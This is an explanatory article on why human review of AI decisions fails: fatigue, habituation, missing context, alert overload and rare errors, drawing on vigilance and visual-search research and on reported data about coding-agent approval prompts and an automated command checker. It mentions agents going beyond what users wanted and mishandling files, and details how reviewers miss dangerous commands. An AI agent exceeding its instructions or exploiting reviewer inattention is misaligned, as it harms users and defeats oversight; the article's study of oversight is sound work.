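# How fatigue, missing context and too many alerts limit human review of AI decisions

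## What is a human reviewer of AI decisions meant to do, and how can the review fail?

In human review of AI decisions, a person examines what an AI system proposes to do or has already done, and can approve, reject or change it. Radiologists do this when software marks a suspected bleed on a scan, and programmers do it when a coding assistant wants to run a command. AI companies and lawmakers rely on human review as a safeguard, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Oversight is a broader term, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when the risks call for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. By that measure, even a conscientious review is ineffective if it prevents no harm.

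### One approval prompt

Much of the recent worry concerns AI agents, AI systems that use tools such as a command line, email or files to carry out a task in several steps. Many agents pause before a risky step and display an approval prompt, a request for permission to take that action.

Suppose a programmer has asked an agent to repair a program that no longer runs, and a prompt appears for her to approve the command `git reset --hard`. Git stores successive versions of a project, and this command returns the project's files to the last version she recorded. The command looks the same whether she recorded her work a minute ago, which makes it routine tidying, or has spent the morning on unrecorded edits, which it would erase.

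Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must detect it and interpret it correctly. For the programmer to answer the prompt well, something on her screen or in her memory must tell her about the unrecorded edits, she must think of them when the prompt appears, and she must know what a "hard" reset does to them. She must also be able to stop the action, which takes her one keystroke. A clerk whose manager forbids overrides, or a driver with half a second to react, may understand the danger and still be unable to act. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, add that the overseer must want to reduce the risk.

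Automated reviewers need context too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated checker that reviews commands from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The checker receives the project's current Git status before a command that could discard uncommitted work. It also looks up whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, since the same upload is ordinary work in one case and a leak in the other. A human reviewer who sees only the command has less information than this checker.

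### Review before, during and after the action

Claude Code offers several kinds of review. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Manual mode the agent stops for permission before most file edits, shell commands and network access. In plan mode, the person approves a whole plan before any editing starts. Another setting lets the agent edit files freely, and the person reads through the changes afterwards. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the person, and manual approvals return only after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. An AI system's escalation rate is the share of its actions that go to a person for a decision. Much of the reviewer's workload depends on this rate, which is high in Manual mode and low in auto mode.

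Supervising a system while it runs is different from approving individual decisions. A safety driver in a self-driving car isn't asked to approve each turn. She has to notice for herself that something is going wrong, and then take over. In its guide *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind because the person can still act before the output takes effect.

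Checks after the AI has acted come too late to prevent anything irreversible, but they let the reviewer look at many cases together, which approval of single actions does not. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the radiologist who corrects one AI-generated report from the developer who follows the same tool over weeks to see whether its accuracy is drifting, and from the compliance officer who can order the hospital to have it retrained. A slow drift may not be visible in any single scan. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore matters less than when that person comes in, what information they have and how many items are waiting.

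### The ironies of automation

The worry that people make poor supervisors of machines is much older than AI agents, and is usually traced to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, and then ask the same operator to watch the automation. She drew on vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who no longer run the process also lose track of its state; some of those who worked by hand used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a sense of it. And where a computer weighs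 more factors, faster, than a person can, the person can check only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task" and asked whose decision should prevail if the computer is there because human judgment was not good enough.

How much of this applies to approval prompts is debatable. A prompt interrupts the reviewer, so she doesn't have to keep watching a display that rarely changes. The programmer also knows what she wants and what she was doing this morning, which the agent may not. Bainbridge's point applies most strongly where the system is better at the task than its reviewer. Sterz and colleagues see that situation in parts of medical diagnostics, where the AI is overseen by the same experts whose errors it should correct.

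In an experiment reported by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers lowered the system's accuracy from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the first block, the participants were right about 81% of the time, which was worse than the system they were checking. In the later blocks they did better than the failing system but worse than participants managed before seeing its advice, and their accuracy fell to 58% in the last block. Only one in eight reported noticing that the system had become less reliable. These figures are a poor guide to rates in a hospital, because the system's accuracy fell steeply in a fixed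 order and the task was an isolated laboratory exercise. However, the researchers propose two standards that are useful in any setting. Successful oversight should either beat the AI alone or at least not fall below what people achieve without it. The participants missed the first standard when the system was good and the second when it was bad.

### Fatigue, context collapse and alert saturation

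Suppose the programmer approves the reset and loses her morning's work. Several different things may have gone wrong, but the log records the same click for all of them.

Review can fail through oversight fatigue, a decline in the quality of review as a person keeps reviewing. For approval prompts, this is commonly called approval fatigue, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as users ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. At least two processes can cause it. One is the vigilance decrement, in which people become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. Another is habituation, in which a person's response to a stimulus weakens because it has been repeated. Habituation does not require tiredness, so someone who has dismissed a dialog box five hundred times can give it the same quick "yes" on Monday morning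 as on Friday night. A rest break may therefore help a tired reviewer but do little for a habituated one.

She may instead have been rested and careful but lacked the facts. However closely she read `git reset --hard`, the command would not show her that a colleague had made the unrecorded edits. In the review of AI decisions, "context collapse" means the loss of the surrounding facts (goal, history, consequences) that a reviewer needs to judge an item. The term first described how separate audiences, such as family, friends and employers, merge into one on social media. Researchers in aviation and other fields use "situation awareness" to mean perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent's user has to keep track of its goal, current state and earlier actions across several sources, and that current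 interfaces do little to support this.

A third possibility is that the dangerous prompt arrived among dozens of needless warnings. Alert saturation occurs when alerts are so numerous, or so often false, that people stop giving each one the attention it needs. Bainbridge already warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators. Saturation can set in long before anyone is tired. For example, a nurse who starts her shift knowing that most alarms on the ward are false has reason to discount the next one, since it is probably false too.

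Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. The programmer shows automation bias if she sees a list of unrecorded files beside the prompt but approves the command anyway, assuming the agent must be right. The approval prompt contains no explicit advice, but the agent's proposal to run a command acts as a recommendation. Complacency is checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. The programmer is complacent if she never looks at the list because the last two hundred commands were fine. The EDPS adopts the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person formally makes but in practice copies from the system.

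Reviewers can also trust an AI too little. Alongside automation bias, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* discusses algorithm aversion, a preference for human predictions even when the algorithm's are more accurate. A reviewer with that preference would reject good decisions.

These causes often occur together in practice. Long sessions lead to habituation, and people have less reason to check an agent that is usually right. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another; for example, showing more context on the screen will not help a reviewer who has stopped reading it.

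### How to tell a good reviewer from a quick one

Signal detection theory provides a way to describe a reviewer's performance without guessing at the causes of errors. Psychologists use it to study judgments based on noisy evidence, and it sorts every yes-or-no decision into one of four outcomes. For a reviewer, refusing a dangerous request is a hit and approving one is a miss. Refusing a harmless request is a false alarm, and approving one is a correct approval (textbooks call this a "correct rejection" because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present). The detection rate is the share of bad items that the reviewer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer flags or rejects.

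From these two rates the theory separates two properties of the reviewer. Sensitivity is how well she tells bad items from good ones. The criterion is how much evidence of danger she requires before she refuses. With H for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, the standard formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of request apart, and a positive c means that she is reluctant to refuse. The simple version assumes that evidence for harmless and for dangerous items varies to the same degree around two different averages, which is an idealisation.

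Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this scheme to people who oversee AI and argue that reliable error detection is crucial to effective oversight. They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, so someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can say whether a reviewer's judgment was a hit or a miss.

In an invented example, an agent sends a reviewer 1,000 requests, ten of which are dangerous. The base rate (the share of reviewed items that are actually bad) is therefore 1%. The reviewer approves 97% of the requests, the same share that Anthropic reports for permission prompts in Claude Code, and refuses the other 30. Those 30 may include all ten dangerous requests or none of them, so we can't tell from the approval rate how many she caught.

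| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 97%, catches all | 10 | 20 | 100% | 2.0% | 98% |
| Approves 97%, catches half | 5 | 25 | 50% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Approves 97%, catches none | 0 | 30 | 0% | 3.0% | 96% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 99% |

The approval rate is identical in the top three rows, so it cannot measure the quality of the review. The share of correct decisions is misleading here because it ranks the person who approves everything above the person who catches every danger. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar problem with a memory test. Someone who looks at 25 faces she saw earlier and answers "yes" to each scores 100%, even if she remembers none of them. Only a test that also includes new faces can show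 whether she remembers the old ones. Similarly, a session with no dangerous requests can't show whether the reviewer would have caught one.

A higher refusal rate does not prove better judgment either. The reviewer who catches half of the dangerous requests has a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.96 and a criterion (c) of about 0.98. If her sensitivity stays the same but she becomes more willing to refuse, moving her criterion to the neutral point (c = 0), she will catch about eight of the ten dangerous requests and refuse roughly 162 harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of each kind of error. It probably is in pill checking, where, according to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption while a miss can lead to a dispensing error. A programmer with a deadline, however, might lose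 patience with the review process after 162 needless refusals. To catch nine of the ten without exceeding 30 refusals, the reviewer would need a d′ of about 3.3, which requires better information or skill, not just stricter habits.

The same arithmetic applies to automated alerts. The share of alerts that point to a real problem is called their positive predictive value. If each refusal in the top row of the table were an alert, that value would be one in three, even though the reviewer in that row misses nothing. When dangers are rare, most alerts can be false even if the false alarm rate is low.

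In ordinary work, nobody knows which requests were dangerous, so the log can't show what share of them reviewers caught. An organisation can estimate this detection rate by planting known errors among real items and counting how many reviewers catch. With only ten planted errors, the estimate is imprecise. If a reviewer catches five, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 19% to 81%. Planting many more errors creates another problem, because reviewers may stop trusting the system. Bainbridge made this objection to artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert.

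## Does a reviewer's judgment get worse as a session goes on?

Psychologists also planted known signals and counted how many a person caught when they first measured the effect of long watching. In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators missed more and more German submarines as a patrol went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The psychologist Norman Mackworth recreated the problem in his laboratory and published the results in 1948. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his apparatus, which projected a clock hand onto a plain white background. For two hours, observers watched the hand move in regular steps and had to report its very occasional double jumps.

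Detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book that applied vigilance research to tank crews. In many later experiments, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. These findings underlie Bainbridge's half-hour limit for people who monitor automated plants.

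Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, according to Klein and Feltmate's (2025) history, *The vigilance decrement*. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that telling staff to concentrate after a missed error may not help.

### What exactly declines?

An observer's detection rate can fall because she has become worse at telling signals from noise (lower sensitivity, d′) or because she now wants more evidence before she reports a signal (a stricter criterion, c). Someone reviewing an AI agent's commands with an increasingly strict criterion would become more reluctant to refuse them.

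Psychologists have argued about this since 1963, when one pair of researchers attributed the decline to the criterion and another pair to sensitivity. In 1977 John Swets reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the decline and often all of it. In 1995, however, a meta-analysis by See and colleagues compared sensitivity at the beginning and end of the watch in 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and found a loss in the vast majority of them. The average loss was 0.73 in standardised units and the median was 0.55.

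That average may be too high, because most observers in these experiments make almost no false alarms. If one of them becomes stricter about what she reports, her hits fall but her false alarms can't fall much further, so the usual formula shows a loss of sensitivity that never happened. Thomson and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2016 by having people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group they mixed in names of other creatures, which produced enough false alarms to measure. Sensitivity appeared to decline when they analysed all the words together, but not when they compared the targets only with the names of other creatures. Other researchers have criticised this argument for ignoring much of the older literature, and Klein and Feltmate think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity losses altogether.

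Observers may also miss more signals because of a third problem, lapses of attention, which can occur whatever their sensitivity or criterion. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated the three by varying the strength of the signal, since a lapse causes misses even when the signal is obvious. The 99 young adults they tested showed all three changes. When other researchers applied the method to a larger existing data set, they found lapses where there had seemed to be a loss of sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) reports changes in bias, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity. The recent evidence therefore favours the explanation that people look less often and report signals less readily over the explanation that they become less able to distinguish signals from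 non-signals.

### Why would attention fade?

The main explanations disagree about what a break is for.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What should a break do? | What should task design do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted attention | Demanding watching uses up a limited mental resource | Restore performance if it is long enough to rest | Make signals easier to see and slow the pace |
| Boredom and mind-wandering | Monotony lets thoughts drift elsewhere | Help even if it is not restful, because it interrupts the monotony | Add variety and moderate difficulty |
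| Costs and benefits | The person still has the capacity but finds the task less and less worth it | Help if it satisfies the wish to do something else | Make the task more interesting or better rewarded |
| Shift in criterion | The person learns how rare signals are and demands more evidence | Do little unless it changes what she expects | Present signals more often and give feedback |

Some of these predictions are inferences, since few of the theories include exact claims about breaks. Reviewers of this research were already complaining in 1962 that the theories were too vague to test, and the complaint is still partly valid.

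Depletion is the most intuitive explanation. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies that support it, in which declines were steeper on harder tasks and worse after a lack of sleep. But they also cite studies in which people did worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once, which fits boredom better. One experiment found that performance declined under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, though later studies did not always reproduce this. The effect of Mackworth's telephone call is also hard to explain as the result of rest.

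Minds wander more as a task goes on, according to *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 68 research reports. That leaves open whether wandering thoughts cause the misses or only accompany them. Thomson and colleagues proposed that mental resources stay constant while the control that keeps them on the task weakens. Cost-benefit theories add that attention drifts because continuing to watch means giving up something more rewarding. In two of the new experiments introduced in the editorial *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), greater motivation and interest reduced the decline, which would be surprising if the capacity were simply gone. However, Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards improve performance only briefly, and Mackworth's exhortations had no effect. Perhaps these results differ because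 being told that a task matters is not the same as finding it worthwhile.

According to the criterion explanation, observers tend to begin by overestimating how many signals they will see, then report fewer as they adjust to the true rate. Craig found strong support for this when he reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978. Expectations formed in training also persist, so people who train with frequent signals later detect more signals than people who train with rare ones, whichever rate they then face. The rarity of real errors can cause misses even in a short session, so its effect should be considered separately from that of time on task.

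Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains the decline. Nearly all the theories allow that an interruption can help, so the lack of a single explanation is less of a problem for anyone arranging review work. The theories differ more sharply over whether to make the work easier or more demanding.

### From radar screens to approval prompts

This research may not fully apply to AI review, because an approval prompt stays on the screen until the person answers, while Mackworth's double jump was over in a moment. Donald Broadbent, one of the founders of research on attention, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals persist in this way. Later work tied losses of sensitivity mainly to tasks in which events arrive every 2.5 seconds or faster and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. Few agents need permission that often, although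 See and colleagues found the losses to be more widespread.

Performance may also decline less on tasks that involve understanding rather than seeing. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* applied a model with attentive and inattentive states to a cognitive monitoring task. Participants lapsed more often over time, but the effects on what they reported were modest and partly cancelled out. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study of mammogram readers whose sensitivity did not fall with time, and suggest that high stakes may help explain this. They also cite realistic studies of automated driving in which drivers became worse at noticing critical events. A safety driver's work is much more like that of Mackworth's radar operator than a programmer's work answering prompts is.

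The Sustained Attention to Response Task may be a better laboratory analogue for the programmer. Participants see a series of digits and press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. The usual mistake is to press for that digit too. Someone reviewing an agent's commands is in a similar position, because they usually approve and rarely refuse. Klein and Feltmate note that researchers link errors on this task to a bias towards responding, and that the digits may be too easy to tell apart for the task to be a good test of vigilance. Both points suggest that habit could become a problem for reviewers before fatigue does. These findings don't settle how people behave with an actual coding agent, which one large experiment has examined.

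### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most Claude Code plans. The company had hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

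Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Therefore, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. If these testers had reviewed the commands the classifier allowed, and had behaved the same way, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

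Testers did worse later in the session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But the decline explains few of the misses, because testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. If they had blocked commands at the early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, and about 870 would still have gone through.

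These figures call for some caution because Anthropic published them to justify a change to a product it sells. Sampling error is a minor concern for the overall rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs only from about 12% to 16%. The test setting is a bigger concern. Testers have no unrecorded work to lose and may assume that nothing in a test environment can do real damage, so they may be less careful than they would be at their own desks. But knowing that someone is watching could make them more careful. It's also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands, because Anthropic calls them "paid developers" in its chart caption and professional testers in the text.

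Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison between early and late commands is also a comparison between different people. Random placement would make the two groups easier to compare, but Anthropic doesn't say how the position was chosen or how many testers were in each group. Suppose the command appeared after a certain number of minutes. Someone who approves everything at a glance gets through more prompts in that time than someone who reads each one, so the "50 or more" group would contain more of the hasty testers. Their low detection rate would then partly reflect their existing habits rather than the effect of reviewing 50 prompts. Even with random placement, testers with short sessions could never enter the late group.

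The published figures are also not enough to identify the kind of decline, because Anthropic reports no false alarm rate for the testers. Suppose testers early in a session refused 3% of harmless commands. Together with their 17% detection rate, that gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.93. If they later caught 5% of dangerous commands and refused 0.5% of harmless ones, their sensitivity would be unchanged, but they would have become more reluctant to refuse. If they had stopped reading about seven prompts in ten and approved those automatically, they would also catch 5%, but they would refuse about 0.9% of harmless commands. The vendor's records of the harmless prompts might be enough to distinguish these cases.

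The classifier's 89% also needs qualifying, because it applies to commands chosen for being clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the company's agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which presents a rival approval system, reports that harm still occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks on one benchmark when Claude Code's classifier was used.

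Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "arguably" a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand, and in August it still recommended personal review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice makes sense only if careful review is much better than what the testers did. The experiment measured how people answer a stream of prompts when nobody has told them that one is dangerous, not how well an expert would judge a single consequential command with ten minutes to check it.

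### Users who stop answering

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that ordinary users approved 97% of prompts, up from 93% in March. The increase does not necessarily mean that users became less careful, because the agent, its users and the commands that trigger a prompt may all have changed in between. Neither figure shows whether judgment declines within a session, since Anthropic does not break them down by time or by number of earlier prompts. The same users reject whole plans far more often than single commands, so they are still able to refuse.

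Many Claude Code users have arranged to see fewer permission prompts, or none. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad. Five per cent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% of users had switched permissions off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

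The experiment behind these figures was limited because every tester had to answer the prompts. A programmer who is tired of prompts can turn them off, and her detection rate for the commands she no longer sees is zero. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of the incidents. Some users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Incident reports don't include the sessions in which automatic approval did no harm, so they can't show how risky it is.

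People who switch prompts off may still be supervising the agent. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which might be a better use of their attention. But practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

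### Tired of prompts, or used to them?

Habit and fatigue are hard to separate in a single session, because time spent reviewing and the number of prompts seen increase together. Research on computer security warnings offers a way to separate them, because researchers follow the same people over days and change the warning.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues recorded brain activity and eye movements as people saw the same warnings repeatedly over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined and only partly recovered from one day to the next. It declined much less for warnings whose appearance kept changing. Tiredness alone would not explain that difference, because it should reduce attention to both kinds of warning.

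The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with permission warnings that appeared when people installed apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings less and less, and again the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance varied. People rested between installations, so fatigue within a session is an unlikely cause. This is the closest parallel to approval prompts, though it differs from approving shell commands because a command's wording changes nearly every time, even if the box around it doesn't.

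The tester who approves a dangerous command after 50 prompts could be tired, habituated or both. To find out, a researcher could vary the number of prompts and the length of the session independently, or give half the participants a break just before the dangerous command. Fatigue or boredom would be the likelier cause if detection recovered after the break, and habituation if it recovered only when the prompt looked different. Anthropic calls the phenomenon "approval fatigue", and others now use the term, but Anthropic's experiment did not test for fatigue specifically.

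### The trouble with "decision fatigue"

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes the habit of switching prompts off to decision fatigue, the idea that making decisions is exhausting and that later decisions therefore get worse. This claim is broader than the vigilance decrement because it covers considered judgments, including ones on which the person is fully engaged. It would apply to a loan officer or a judge as much as to somebody watching a clock.

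The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges whose days were split into three sessions by two food breaks. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The paper suggested that judges who had made many decisions fell back on the easiest one, which was to leave the prisoner's situation unchanged. If the same happens in a coding session, a tired reviewer will tend to approve, because that is the easiest decision there.

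An effect that large is suspicious. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out in the same year that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who won much less often whatever the time of day, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they accounted for legal representation. But Glöckner showed in 2016 that fully alert judges could also produce some of the pattern. Favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will leave mostly short refusals for the end of the session. His simulations suggested that the original study had overestimated the effect. Anthropic's comparison of early and late commands has the same problem, because the order of the commands was not random and something other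 than lateness may explain the difference.

The evidence for the psychological mechanism is also weak. Decision fatigue got much of its credibility from ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that earlier efforts use up. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues published a replication with 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories, which found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. A second collaboration, led by Vohs and published in 2021, involved 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06. These experiments used short laboratory tasks, so they can't rule out that eight hours of difficult decisions wear people down, but they remove much of the reason to expect this within minutes.

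In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025), Andersson and colleagues looked for the effect in records from a national telephone service where health professionals judge how urgently callers need care. They registered their predictions before the analysis, and the data favoured the absence of decision fatigue. The nature of the work may explain the result. Unlike someone approving commands, these professionals get a new story from every caller and have to ask questions to hear it, so they have little opportunity to answer without listening.

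There is strong evidence that people detect fewer brief, rare signals during monotonous watching, often within half an hour, and good evidence that they pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times. Both findings make a decline over a long run of approval prompts plausible, but the estimate of its size comes from one company's experiment, with an uncertain comparison between early and late. The evidence does not support a general rule that each decision makes the next one worse. An organisation that uses the parole study to justify a fixed daily limit on each reviewer's decisions may be limiting the wrong thing, since fifty identical prompts in twenty minutes probably harm judgment more than fifty varied cases spread over a day.

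## Why do reviewers miss errors when the AI is usually right?

Suppose the programmer's agent has proposed 200 harmless commands in a row. Even if she has just come back from a break, she has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. That expectation can make her miss a dangerous command in two ways. Dangerous commands are rare, and people find rare things less often than common ones. She also has some trust in the agent by now, which can make her complacent. Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mostly on people who search pictures unaided, and the effect of trust on people who supervise machines.

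### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping photographs. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as Fleck and Mitroff (2007) recount in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Psychologists call this rise in misses at low base rates the low-prevalence effect. In a 2007 repeat with realistic X-rays of baggage, searchers missed 46% of the targets when they were rare.

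*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram, unlike the signals in vigilance experiments, stays in view until the radiologist moves on. This may protect a reviewer from the vigilance decrement, but people still missed rare targets in experiments where the targets stayed in view.

The overall error rate may also understate the problem, because each kind of error is rarer still. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may exist because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked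 like. A reviewer of AI decisions has the same difficulty with a type of failure she has never seen.

### Do searchers quit too early or demand too much evidence?

Wolfe and colleagues first suggested that people stop searching too soon. After a long run of displays with no target, they answer "nothing there" faster and faster, until they answer too quickly to find a target that is there.

Fleck and Mitroff thought that many searchers notice the target, but only after pressing the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to search for tools and let half of them correct their previous answer. People who couldn't make corrections missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when one in ten did and 31% when one in fifty did. Those who could make corrections missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Someone who approves an agent's command by reflex can't take back the approval if the command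 runs immediately.

That study had only ten people in each group, though, and its displays were simple. *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) responded to that study using simulated baggage. Haste doesn't fully explain the misses either. In another experiment, searchers who received "speeding tickets" for fast answers slowed down but still missed many rare targets.

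Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested the early-stopping explanation by putting a target in 98% of simulated bags. People raised more false alarms, which is consistent with needing less evidence to say "present". But they did not say "present" any faster, according to the abstract that Schneier on Security reproduces in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, so habit alone doesn't seem to speed people up. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that searchers set two thresholds, one for how much evidence makes an object a target and another for how long to look before giving up. When targets are rare, searchers require more evidence and give up sooner.

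*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the best summary of the evidence, is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people used a much stricter criterion, meaning they needed more evidence before reporting one. Theeffect was 1.80 in standardised units. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, changed by an average of 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the criterion shift is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

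When people's answers suggest that they require stronger evidence before reporting a target (a stricter criterion), they may also be stopping their search early, since looking at fewer objects makes them say "nothing there" more often. Eye-tracking studies have found both problems. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) explains that people look directly at fewer objects when targets are rare. They are also more likely to dismiss a rare target even after looking straight at it.

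Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012) suggest in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* that people need more evidence to report a rare target because they try to make about as many misses as false alarms. When half the items are bad, this strategy leads to a neutral criterion. When few are bad, it leads to a high miss rate, because there are many more opportunities for a false alarm. The reviewer from the earlier example has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.96 and sees ten dangerous requests among 1,000. To balance her errors, she would have to miss about seven dangerous requests and refuse about seven harmless ones, so she would catch 31% of the dangerous requests. If half of the requests were dangerous, she would catch 84% with the same skill and strategy.

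Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Reviewers of AI decisions seldom get such regular feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. However, a programmer sees most of the commands she approves run without visible harm, which could also strengthen her expectation that there is nothing to find.

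Rare targets may also lead to misses by making the work boring. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After one in four searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of targets often added little to their predictions of misses. The researchers concluded that rarity probably also has some direct effect, so the title overstates their conclusion. They did not control whose mind wandered or when, so the results can't establish that wandering caused the misses. But if boredom is much of the problem, the effect of rarity overlaps with the decline in performance over a session more than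 the older experiments suggested.

### Do experts do better?

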